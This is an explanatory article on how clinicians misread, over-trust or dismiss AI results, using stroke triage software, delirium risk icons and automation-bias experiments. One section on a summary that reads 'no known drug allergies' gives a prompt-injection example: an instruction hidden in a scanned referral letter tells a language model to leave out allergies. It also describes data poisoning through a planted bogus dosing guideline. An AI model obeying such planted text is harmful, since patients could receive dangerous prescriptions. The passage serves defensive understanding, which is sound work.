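# Misread and manipulated AI results in clinical care: how clinicians are misled and how to prevent it

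## How AI results reach clinicians and where they can mislead

Artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical care is mostly software that has learned patterns from large collections of scans, records or text and applies them to a new patient. Clinicians usually see only its output, the AI result, which may be a flag, a score, a marked image, a drafted text or a recommendation. They remain responsible for what they do with it, so safety depends on how they interpret the result as well as on how often it is right.

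A flag is a yes-or-no signal, such as an alert in the electronic record that a ward patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A score expresses the likelihood of a finding as a number. For example, JLK LVO, a Korean program for stroke scans, rates the likelihood of a blocked artery in each scan from 0 to 1. A marked image shows where a possible finding is. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible polyp on the screen while the doctor is still moving the camera. Drafted text comes from a large language model (LLM), and a typical example is a reply to a patient's message that the physician edits and sends. A recommendation proposes an action, such as changing a drug's dose.

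AI systems are now common in clinical practice, at least in the United States. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February, 72% reported using at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. About 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to summarize charts, 19% to draft replies to patients and 17% to assist diagnosis. Physicians volunteered for the survey and reported their own use, so the true figures may be lower. Clinicians who have an AI tool also may not use it for every patient. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) cites a large English study in which clinicians in the AI group used their stroke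 software for only 53% of patients.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and only 11 concerned documentation and administration. Most of what researchers know about misleading results therefore comes from diagnostic tasks such as image reading, while the applications physicians most often report using produce text.

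### One stroke scan, from scanner to decision

In a large vessel occlusion (LVO), a clot blocks one of the big arteries of the brain. Specialists can often pull the clot out through a catheter (thrombectomy), but the benefit shrinks with time, and many hospitals must first transfer the patient elsewhere. Doctors look for the blockage with CT angiography, a CT scan taken after injecting dye to make the arteries visible. Stroke software analyzes the same scan and alerts a specialist to a suspected blockage, while the usual reading of the scan goes ahead.

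The US Food and Drug Administration regulates this software as a medical device. The maker of one product, Brainomix 360 Triage LVO, describes how its results reach clinicians in a summary that FDA (2024) published with the product's corrected clearance letter. The scan goes from the scanner or the hospital's image archive to a server, where an algorithm processes it. The server sends the output to the company's cloud, which sends a notification to a phone. In testing, this took between 86 and 178 seconds. A clinician must then read the notification and act on it, so the chain has six links: input, model, transfer, display, reading and action.

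Errors can start with the input. *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions* traces the false alarms of two stroke programs. Of the 32 it lists for RAPID LVO, six came from the timing of the dye and one from the patient moving. Users can also add input. Brainomix's e-CTA program, for example, lets them enter which side of the brain the stroke has affected. In *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke*, Mair, White and colleagues (2023) found that e-CTA correctly identified 80% of scans without an arterial abnormality when they entered the side and 63% when they did not. The comparison isn't clean, because they had the side on file for only some patients. Still, a clinician who enters the wrong side may well get a result slanted toward the mistake and take it as independent confirmation.

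The model makes errors even on good scans, and four standard measures describe them. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Brainomix tested its triage product on 308 scans, 140 of which showed an occlusion. The software flagged 126 of the 140 (sensitivity 90%) and left 156 of the other 168 unflagged (specificity 93%). A doctor who sees a flag on their phone also needs to know how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of flagged cases that have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that do not have it.

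Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people scanned. Brainomix had enriched its sample so that nearly half the patients had an occlusion, and 126 of its 138 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 91%. Olive-Gadea and colleagues give a figure of 11% for low-prevalence settings. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 scans would produce 99 true flags and about 64 false ones. The positive predictive value would fall to 61% with the same software. About 837 scans would be unflagged, including 11 with missed occlusions, for a negative predictive value of almost 99%.

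Many AI programs give each scan a score and flag the scan if the score passes a threshold. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on this threshold, which the clinician may never see. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs on the scans of 176 patients at a Korean hospital (JLK, which makes one of them, is among the authors' affiliations). With its threshold at 0.5, JLK LVO had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%. At 0.07 it would have caught 91% of occlusions, but specificity would have dropped to 80%. Such a score looks like a probability, but a clinician can read it as one only if the program is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it is, about 80 of every 100 scans that score 0.8 will have an occlusion. A program can rank scans in nearly the right order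 and still be poorly calibrated.

The software also covers some arteries poorly or not at all. In the Korean comparison, sensitivity for blockages in the M2 segment, a branch further along the middle cerebral artery, was 30% for JLK LVO and 40% for RAPID CTA, though there were very few such cases. Brainomix intends its triage product only for the end of the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, so the product is not meant to detect M2 blockages.

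Transfer can fail without anyone noticing. Mair and colleagues got no result for 123 of 668 scans, and 107 of those failures happened during upload at the first attempt. They were sending old trial scans in batches, and routine care seems to do better. Olive-Gadea and colleagues studied two Catalan hospitals, where processing of the plain CT scan failed for 5 of 136 transferred patients and the images of another five never reached the software. When a specialist relies on alerts, the lack of one may mean that the software found nothing or that it never received the scan. Transfer is also one of the places where an intruder could change a result.

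The display determines how much of this information reaches the clinician. The Brainomix phone app shows a compressed preview with a permanent warning that it is not for diagnosis, and the clinician must open the full images on a proper viewer before making any decision about care. Other programs return their findings to the image archive. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* shows the output as a red box around the suspected blockage. Two of its published examples are false positives, with one box around a sharp bend in an artery and the other around an aneurysm. A box at least gives the clinician a place to check. Some systems add an explanation, such as a heatmap or a list of weighted factors, to indicate what influenced the result. By contrast, the Catalan neurologists received only a "high" or "low" probability from the plain CT scan and had no immediate way to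 check it.

Clinicians can also misread the numbers an AI program reports. RAPID CTA reports the density of the vessels on one side of the brain as a percentage of the other side, so a low number signals a likely occlusion. JLK LVO's scale runs the opposite way. A doctor who moves between hospitals could understand both programs and still confuse their scales late at night. A missing alert is even easier to misread. The FDA reminded hospitals in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) that an unflagged scan may contain an occlusion. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low score as active reassurance.

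Finally, a clinician has to act on the result, and even one that has passed through every earlier step can make little difference to the decision. In the Catalan study, 41 of the 62 patients with a "high" prediction on plain CT went on to thrombectomy, but so did 20 of the 69 with a "low" one. The time from arrival to the transfer request did not change measurably after the hospitals began sharing the AI results with the neurologists. Olive-Gadea and colleagues suggest that the neurologists preferred to rely on clinical and imaging findings they could see for themselves. This is hard to confirm because the hospitals also began doing far more CT angiography over the same period (28% of patients before, 81% after).

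### Four ways to go wrong

An AI result is either true or false when it reaches the screen, and the clinician may misunderstand it, accept it or reject it. False results also need to be divided by origin, because different people can prevent each kind. A wrong result is false because of the system's own unintended error. A distorted result is false or slanted because of something in the input, such as a mistake in the record or the clinician's own guess. A manipulated result is one that somebody has deliberately changed through the input, the model, its instructions or the transfer to the screen.

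| Case | Stroke example | Where the fault enters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result misread | The software finds nothing in the arteries it covers; the doctor concludes that no artery is blocked | Display, reading |
| Wrong result accepted | The software takes a narrowed artery for a blocked one; the hospital transfers the patient | Model |
| Distorted or manipulated result accepted | A user enters the wrong side of the brain, or an intruder suppresses an alert; the doctor relies on what appears | Input for distortion; any link up to the display for manipulation |
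| Correct result rejected | After a run of false alarms, the doctor swipes away a true one | Reading, action |

Accepting a false result often involves automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. This bias produces two types of error, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* gives their usual definitions. A commission error is following wrong advice, even when the clinician has information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants made both types of error, acting on false alerts and missing dangerous prescriptions when the software raised no alert. How often clinicians follow wrong advice varies a good deal with the task and setting.

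Rejecting correct AI results can do as much harm as accepting wrong ones. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing judgment, describes a nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she has examined and found stable. After weeks of false positives, she dismisses such alerts by reflex and will dismiss a true one just as quickly, a problem known as alert fatigue. Stroke care already has the conditions for alert fatigue, since *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* puts false notifications at up to 20–30% of cases in routine use. Some clinicians also distrust software for other reasons, including its opacity and the loss of autonomy they feel when using it. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* uses the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to ignore or reject AI advice even when it is correct.

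The goal is for clinicians to accept AI results when they are right and reject them when they are wrong, which is called appropriate reliance, rather than to trust AI more or less overall. A stern warning on every alert, for example, might stop some doctors from following false alerts but lead others to dismiss true ones. A review of 45 studies, summarized on the page for Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, ends with much the same advice to researchers, using the term "appropriate trust".

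### The same sentence from three causes

Clinicians need some sign that a result is false before they can reject it, and there may be no such sign on the screen. Suppose an emergency physician reads "no known drug allergies" in an LLM's summary of a new patient's record, but the patient reacts severely to penicillin. The summary would look the same whether the model dropped an allergy that was in the record (a wrong result), repeated an error from years ago when a clerk ticked the wrong box (a distorted result), or followed an instruction to leave allergies out that somebody had hidden in a scanned referral letter.

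The hidden line is an example of prompt injection, text placed in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. An attacker could also use data poisoning, which means planting false material in the data a model learns from or retrieves, such as a bogus dosing guideline in the reference library it searches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes both terms in its standard vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, most recently published as NIST (2025).

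The cause of the error determines which check would catch it. If the model dropped the allergy by mistake or because of a hidden instruction, the physician can find it in the full record. Opening the record would not reveal the clerk's mistake, because the record agrees with the summary; only the patient, a relative or another hospital can correct it. The repairs also differ. A model that drops allergies needs a fix from its supplier, and the hospital can look for the fault by running the model on known records. That test would not detect a prompt injection, because the model behaves normally until it processes the planted text. After an injection, the hospital has to trace the letter, close the route by which it came in, and search for other patients whose summaries were affected by the same text.

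A hospital can estimate from past cases how often a model errs and plan its checks around that rate. But an attacker chooses the patient and the moment, and may well choose ones that nobody checks, so checks planned around a low error rate give little protection against manipulation.

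## Finding out how clinicians will misread a correct result

Testing software for errors will not show how clinicians misread it, because in a misreading the result itself is correct. The trouble starts when somebody takes it to mean more than it does. A hospital can find many of these misreadings in advance by working through what the screen can show:

1. List every result the system can give, on every screen where it appears, including a blank.
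2. Write what each one means, in a full sentence.
3. Write what a hurried user may take it to mean.
4. Name the harm to a patient if the user acts on the mistaken meaning.
5. Rank the pairs of intended and mistaken meanings, so that the worst get attention first.

The list should come from the live system as well as the manual. An assessor can send the software a scan that it can't process and check what appears on the phone, in the image archive and in the patient's record, which may all differ. The list should also include anything shown around the result, such as a heatmap that a doctor could take for the outline of a lesion. Drafted text can also have blanks, as when a summary doesn't mention allergies.

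For the third step, it helps to write out the meaning in full and then cross out the qualifying words. "The software found no suspected blockage in the internal carotid artery or the first segment of the middle cerebral artery" becomes "no blockage". It also helps to show the real screen to a few future users, including someone who works nights and someone new from another hospital, and ask what they would do next. One wrong answer from a competent doctor proves that a misreading happens, though half a dozen answers can't show how common it is. For most of the misreadings below, researchers haven't established even that they happen.

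### The missing flag

The best evidence from actual use concerns stroke software. In April 2022, the FDA wrote to US health care providers about programs that prioritize scans with a suspected large vessel occlusion. According to FDA, information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know the software was only for prioritizing. A doctor who used it for diagnosis, or for arteries outside its design, could miss an occlusion or find it late, and the agency warned of injury and death. It made five recommendations to providers:

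1. Know that the software only flags suspected findings, and never let it replace an imaging physician's reading.
2. Recognize that it cannot rule out an occlusion, so an unflagged scan may still contain one.
3. Recognize that it can improve workflow when used as intended, to put suspected cases first.
4. Recognize that it takes no scan out of the reading queue, and that a physician still reads unflagged scans to the usual standard.
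5. Know which arteries the maker designed and tested it for, and check the labeling or ask the manufacturer if in doubt.

The letter is evidence that the regulator saw a problem in practice, but it describes no individual cases and gives no count, so it is not evidence of how often the problem occurs. In July 2023 the agency updated the letter to add a new study it had funded of two stroke products, but did not change the recommendations.

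Members of the American College of Radiology (ACR) worked on that study, and the college's announcement suggests how the confusion may arise. ACR (2023) pointed out that results commonly reach decision makers on the manufacturer's own phone app within minutes, with little or no warning that they are for triage only. The treating doctor may then act before a radiologist has checked anything. The college represents radiologists and has an interest in keeping them involved, and it described this as a potential risk without measuring how often it happens. Still, a doctor reading results on a phone while treating a patient is the kind of hurried user to plan for.

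A scan that the software doesn't flag can still show an occlusion, as a series presented in 2021 by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York illustrates. They ran the program Viz LVO on 1,139 CT angiography scans, 144 of which showed an occlusion. NeurologyLive's *Viz LVO Software Accurately Detects LVOs in Real-World Setting* gives the sensitivity as 59.7% and the specificity as 91.5%, so the software flagged about 86 of the occlusions and missed 58. It also flagged about 85 of the 995 scans without an occlusion, so only about half of its 171 flags were correct. A doctor who treated all 968 unflagged scans as clear would have been wrong about 58 of them, or 6%.

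Readers cannot tell this from the headline accuracy of 87.5%. Software that never flagged anything would have been 87.4% accurate on the same scans, because most of the patients had no occlusion.

These figures depend heavily on which arteries the researchers counted. Sensitivity was 91.0% for the end of the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery (M1), but fell to 76.2% once they added the M2 segment further along. NeurologyLive does not list the other arteries included in the 59.7% figure, but the number of missed occlusions can be roughly estimated from the published percentages. Of the 144 occlusions, the software missed about six of 67 in the carotid artery or M1, 18 of 34 in M2, and 34 of 43 elsewhere. Most of the occlusions on unflagged scans were therefore in places where the software performed poorly or that it may never have covered. When only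 the carotid artery and M1 were counted, fewer than 1% of unflagged scans contained an occlusion.

*Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* notes that makers intend most current programs for detecting large vessel occlusion only for the internal carotid artery and M1. A neurologist who thinks "large vessel occlusion" covers every large artery in the head could wrongly take a blank result to mean that all of them are clear. In that study, the program alone would have missed 11 occlusions that were eligible for thrombectomy, eight of them in M2.

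The Mount Sinai scans date from May 2019 to July 2020, and the software has changed since, so the figures are historical. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst, 2023), which the FDA added to its letter, found a similar pattern with two products at two hospitals. The products' sensitivities were 85% and 91% for blockages in the carotid artery and M1. They fell to 69% and 76% when M2 was added, and to 60% and 59% for all the proximal segments, including arteries at the back of the brain.

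More recent figures look better, but they vary widely between studies. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies, the newest from 2024, with 10,937 patients in total, and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 52% to 98%, and for M2 occlusions alone from 13% to 86%. In the one study that examined the back of the brain, the software found none of the occlusions there.

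Ha and colleagues compared RAPID CTA and JLK LVO in Korean patients from June 2024 to February 2025. Both products had a sensitivity of 83%, well above the figure in the older Mount Sinai series. Their negative predictive value was only 93%, so about 7% of unflagged scans had an occlusion. This was slightly more than at Mount Sinai because 30% of the Korean patients had an occlusion, compared with 13% there. Adding a second program would not have helped much, since each product missed nine occlusions and both missed the same six of them, all in M2 branches.

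Some blanks mean the software never produced a result. Kunst found this for 79 of 704 scans at one hospital (11%) and 20 of 642 at the other (3%). The list therefore needs separate lines for "analyzed, nothing suspected" and "not analyzed", even if the two look identical on the phone.

### What a flag is worth

Doctors can make the opposite mistake with a flag. If they are told that the software has a specificity of 95%, they may conclude that a flag is 95% likely to be right. This confuses specificity with positive predictive value, which changes with the frequency of occlusions, even within a single hospital.

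Yahav-Dovrat's *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Powered Identification of Large-Vessel Occlusions* tested Viz LVO on all 1,167 head and neck CT angiography scans at a stroke center in 2018 and early 2019. Occlusions were present in 6.4% of all scans and 17.8% of the 404 scans that doctors had ordered under the stroke protocol. Sensitivity was almost the same in both groups (81% and 82%), but the negative predictive value was 99% for all scans and 96% for stroke-protocol scans. When Viz LVO flagged nothing, an occlusion was therefore about three times as likely to be present in patients whom doctors already suspected of having a stroke as in the full set of scans.

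The table applies the pooled sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 95% to those two frequencies.

| Per 1,000 scans | 6.4% have an occlusion | 17.8% have an occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 56 | 155 |
| False flags | 47 | 41 |
| Share of flags that are true | 54% | 79% |
| Unflagged scans | 897 | 804 |
| Unflagged scans with an occlusion | 8 (0.9%) | 23 (2.9%) |

If a hospital extends its stroke software from suspected strokes to every head and neck scan, each flag becomes much less likely to indicate a real stroke. Doctors who learned to trust the flags on suspected strokes may not notice the change.

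### How well clinicians estimate these numbers

Clinicians are generally poor at this kind of estimate. The main US study, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), surveyed primary care practitioners in several states on paper. Of the 723 invited, 553 completed the survey, about half of them doctors still in training. Each respondent read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians set the correct ranges from published evidence.

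| Case and test | Before the test: evidence / median estimate | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42% / 80% | 46–65% / 95% | 10–19% / 50% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3% / 5% | 3–9% / 50% | under 0.05% / 5% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise stress test | 1–4.4% / 10% | 2–11% / 70% | 0.43–2.5% / 5% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 0–1% / 20% | 0–8.3% / 80% | 0–0.11% / 5% |

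The survey also asked about an imaginary test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The median estimate of the chance that a person with a positive result had the disease was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones. For a person with a negative result, the median estimate was 5%, but the correct answer is zero because the test detects every case.

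Much of the error came from practitioners overestimating the chance of disease before the test. They also misjudged how much a result should change the odds, which Morgan and colleagues measured separately by dividing each practitioner's odds of disease after the test by their odds before it. A positive stress test should roughly double the odds, but the typical practitioner multiplied them by 21. A negative mammogram should cut the odds to a quarter or less, but the typical practitioner didn't lower them at all. For chest X-rays and urine cultures, practitioners adjusted the odds by closer to the right amount, but their estimates before the test were wrong.

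The fully trained doctors in the survey also gave a median of 95% for the imaginary test, though specialists in diagnosis might do better than a sample with so many trainees. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a similar problem outside the United States, in a survey of 414 family physicians in five districts of Istanbul. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10% in a case where the evidence supported 0.2%. For colorectal cancer, their median estimate was 5%, while the evidence supported 0.06%.

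*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier experiments that gave clinicians all the numbers they needed as conditional probabilities. The clinicians often confused the positive predictive value with sensitivity and reached the right answer in only 10% of cases. One way training can address this is by changing the format of the numbers.

None of these studies used AI results. They concern mammograms, cultures and invented tests, so applying them to AI flags is an inference. Clinicians had ordered some of these tests for years, and I see no obvious reason why they would do better with software that is newer to them and whose local figures they may never have seen.

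### Scores and colors

A clinician could read a stroke score of 95 out of 100 as a 95% chance of an occlusion. *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package* (Yum, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared JLK LVO's scores with expert readings for 796 patients at six Korean hospitals. Some of its authors work for the manufacturer. The raw scores, if read as probabilities, would imply 100 occlusions for every 79 that existed. An occlusion was present in 80% of patients who scored between 90 and 100, and in 56% of those who scored between 60 and 90.

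Yum and colleagues recalibrated the scores mathematically, and the corrected scores matched well overall at the six hospitals. At a seventh, they were wrong in the other direction, with about a third more occlusions than they predicted. Yum and colleagues eventually sorted the scores into four broad bands, from "unlikely" to "suggestive". Even then, 91% of patients in the top band had an occlusion at the seventh hospital, compared with 80% at the first six. Every patient at the six hospitals had had a stroke or a transient ischemic attack, so the same score would probably be weaker evidence of an occlusion in an emergency department that scans people with dizziness and migraine.

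Colors can be harder to interpret than scores because clinicians can't see the underlying number. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* (Franceschini, Valentini and colleagues, 2026) examines software that predicts delirium, an acute state of confusion, on a trauma ward in Graz, Austria. A red icon beside the patient's name means "very high risk", a yellow icon means "high risk", and no icon means low risk. The developers set red to mark the top 5% of predicted risks and yellow to mark the next 10%.

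A percentile only ranks patients against each other, so on a ward where delirium is rare, the top 5% could still have a low risk. But a nurse who sees a red icon may well think the patient is likely to become delirious. In Graz, 106 of the 296 patients with a red icon on the day of admission (36%) had delirium by the study's definition, compared with 17% of those with a yellow icon and 2% of those with no icon. The 36% is probably a little high, because the study counted 21 patients as delirious based on an earlier hospital stay, and the software automatically gives patients with that history the highest risk. Without those patients, it would be about 31%.

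Red icons were also more common than intended, appearing for 15% of the ward's patients instead of 5%, presumably because the developers had set the cutoffs on a broader group of patients. So a nurse who knew from the manual that red meant the top 5% would still have been wrong about this ward.

The missing icon should have its own entry. It meant low risk, but 24 of the 189 patients with delirium had no icon. A hospital that installs such a tool should check whether the icon is also missing when a prediction fails. Franceschini and colleagues tested the predictions but not how nurses read the icons, so these misreadings are plausible rather than documented.

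### Predictions taken for diagnoses

The delirium software estimates whether a patient will become delirious at some point during the stay. Nurses on the same ward also used the 4AT, a short bedside test for delirium that is present now. Someone could easily take a red icon to mean that the patient is already confused, or skip the bedside test because there is no icon. Either tool can also look much worse than it is if it is judged on the other's task. When a single day's 4AT score was used to predict later delirium, it identified 28% of cases, but the test's sensitivity for current delirium was 87% in a meta-analysis that Franceschini and colleagues cite.

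A red icon can also start to look like a false alarm if nurses respond to it with measures that prevent delirium, because fewer red patients then develop it. Franceschini and colleagues did not measure the effect of prevention, so the 36% doesn't show how many red patients would have become delirious without it.

Stroke scores can be misread in a similar way, because an occlusion on a scan may not be the cause of today's symptoms. In Yum and colleagues' data, occlusions unrelated to the current stroke had a median score of 99.1, almost the same as the 99.8 for those that had caused it. A very high score can therefore correctly indicate an occlusion that has nothing to do with the current emergency. A high score is also not enough to decide on treatment, and only 49% of patients in the top band were treated through a catheter.

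There is evidence that clinicians treat patients because of results like this from ordinary tests. One case in Morgan and colleagues' survey was a man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty passing it. In such a patient, a positive culture shows that bacteria are present but is weak evidence that they are causing disease, yet 71% of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics. Clinicians may respond the same way to a sepsis score or a marked nodule, but that is an untested guess.

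### Ranking the pairs

A misreading should rank high if the harm is severe, the result appears often, and no later step is likely to catch the mistake in time. I would not multiply these into one score, because for most misreadings of a given result, nobody knows how often clinicians make them. Evidence that a misreading occurs should affect its rank less than one might expect. A documented misreading needs a remedy now, but a plausible one that could kill a patient shouldn't wait for a study, since asking six users about it takes only an afternoon.

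The order below is a judgment for a hospital that has all of these tools, with the most urgent first.

| What appears | What it means | What a hurried user may think | Possible harm | Evidence for the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag on an analyzed stroke scan | The software suspects nothing in the arteries it covers | No large artery is blocked | Late or missed thrombectomy | Reported from use by the FDA; frequency unknown |
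| No flag because the analysis failed | The software has no result | The software found nothing | Late or missed thrombectomy | Failures documented; misreading plausible |
| A summary with no mention of allergies | The model included none | The patient has none | A dangerous prescription | Plausible |
| A stroke flag on a phone | Read this scan first | The patient has an occlusion | Needless transfer | Confusion about purpose reported by the FDA; frequency unknown |
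| A positive result for a rare disease | Disease is more likely than before, but may still be unlikely | The patient probably has it | Needless tests and treatment | Documented for conventional tests; plausible for AI |
| No delirium icon | Lower predicted risk during the stay | The patient is not confused now | Skipped bedside test | Plausible |
| A stroke score of 95 | A high rank; 80–91% of patients in the top band had an occlusion | A 95% chance of a new, treatable occlusion | Overconfident decision to treat | Poor calibration documented; misreading plausible |
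| A red delirium icon | High predicted risk; about a third had delirium in one study | The patient is or will become delirious | Treatment for a condition that isn't there | Plausible |
| A low number on RAPID CTA's density scale | An occlusion is likely | An occlusion is unlikely | Delay | Plausible |

The missing flag ranks first partly because it is so common. In the Mount Sinai series, 85% of scans had no flag. The imaging physician's reading should catch any occlusions in those scans, but perhaps not before the specialist has stopped looking at the case. The reversed scale ranks last because it is mostly a risk for people who move between products, but a hospital can fix it with a line of text and may as well do that first.

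## Estimating how often clinicians accept a wrong result

A clinician can understand an AI result correctly and still accept it when it is wrong. The harm depends on how often the system errs and how often clinicians accept its errors. Accuracy studies measure only how often the system errs. To measure acceptance, researchers need an experiment in which they know which results are wrong and how clinicians would have handled the same cases without AI, because clinicians also make mistakes on their own. Most of the best-known experiments lack that comparison.

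### Wrong advice on images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

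| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, a typical inexperienced reader chose the correct category two or three times, and a typical very experienced reader five or six times. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal.

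Inexperienced readers may have copied fewer than 80% of the wrong suggestions, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can also choose a wrong one independently. The comparison is also between different mammograms, rather than the same mammograms with and without a suggestion, so some of the 12 may have been harder to read. Still, the 60-point drop is probably too large for harder images to explain all of it.

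In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some of the scans, the software had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

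Experience protected readers completely in one experiment and only partly in the other. Both experiments had few senior readers, and the tasks differed, so the difference in results may not mean much. The review from Vanderbilt University found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. In some of them, experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. A hospital could reasonably look for accepted errors among junior staff first, but it shouldn't assume that senior staff never accept them.

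Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a real program that made its own errors. The participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-ray images and sometimes report on them. Each participant received three examinations at random from a set of 21 covering the arm and hand. They first judged the images alone, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the program's verdict of "pathology" or "no pathology" with a confidence percentage. The program had performed well on its original test images but classified only 12 of these 21 examinations correctly. It labelled one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

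Participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% when the program was right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% when it was wrong. Students lost 9.6 points and radiographers 4.3. Students said the program's answer had changed their minds in 32.7% of responses, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. These losses in accuracy are much smaller than the one in mammography, perhaps because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the program's.

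The radiography figures have other weaknesses. Accuracy of about 50% on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing. Only three of the 94 participants viewed the images on a diagnostic workstation, while 40 used a phone. Rainey and colleagues report statistical significance for the gain but not for the loss.

### Wrong advice on diagnoses

In the experiments on images, the AI gave a category, a mark or a verdict. An LLM can also give reasons for a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wrong LLM recommendations on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o,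 along with conventional sources. Twenty-two physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other 22 received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the result also includes people who never looked at the advice.

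The 14-point loss probably understates the effect on the cases that contained errors, because half of the flawed group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three cases would average about 28 points.

Neither group in the trial worked without AI, so the difference in their scores may have come from sound advice helping one group, flawed advice harming the other, or both. The trial therefore doesn't show that the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have.

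Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the term "automation bias" for this result. They argue that the trial shows the ordinary effect of bad advice, like that from a mistaken colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups got advice from the same source and only its quality differed. It is also sensible to give some weight to an adviser who is usually right, even though this sometimes means following a mistake. A defender of the term could reply that many of these physicians evidently failed to catch the errors despite having other sources at hand and training in how to doubt the output, but people also fail to check what colleagues tell them.

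An experiment could settle this by giving two groups of physicians identically worded wrong suggestions, telling one group that they came from an AI and the other that they came from a colleague. A third group would work without advice. The AI and the colleague would need the same stated track record, since it is reasonable to rely more on a more accurate adviser. If the AI label changed more decisions than the colleague label, automation would have an effect beyond that of a colleague's advice. If the two labels had the same effect, the objection would stand. Another group could receive the suggestions in a real colleague's words, to test whether the model's fluency persuades people regardless of the label.

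*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compares consultations with and without visible AI advice. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the physicians could see them only in a randomly chosen subset. The researchers therefore knew what the assistant had suggested even when its suggestions were hidden from the physicians.

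After adjustment, the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestions visible and 38.8% with them hidden. More than two-thirds of the agreement would apparently have occurred with the suggestions hidden. The cases were deliberately difficult and may have misled both the physician and the assistant. The physician also steered the conversation that the assistant worked from, so a physician's mistaken hunch could have shaped its suggestion.

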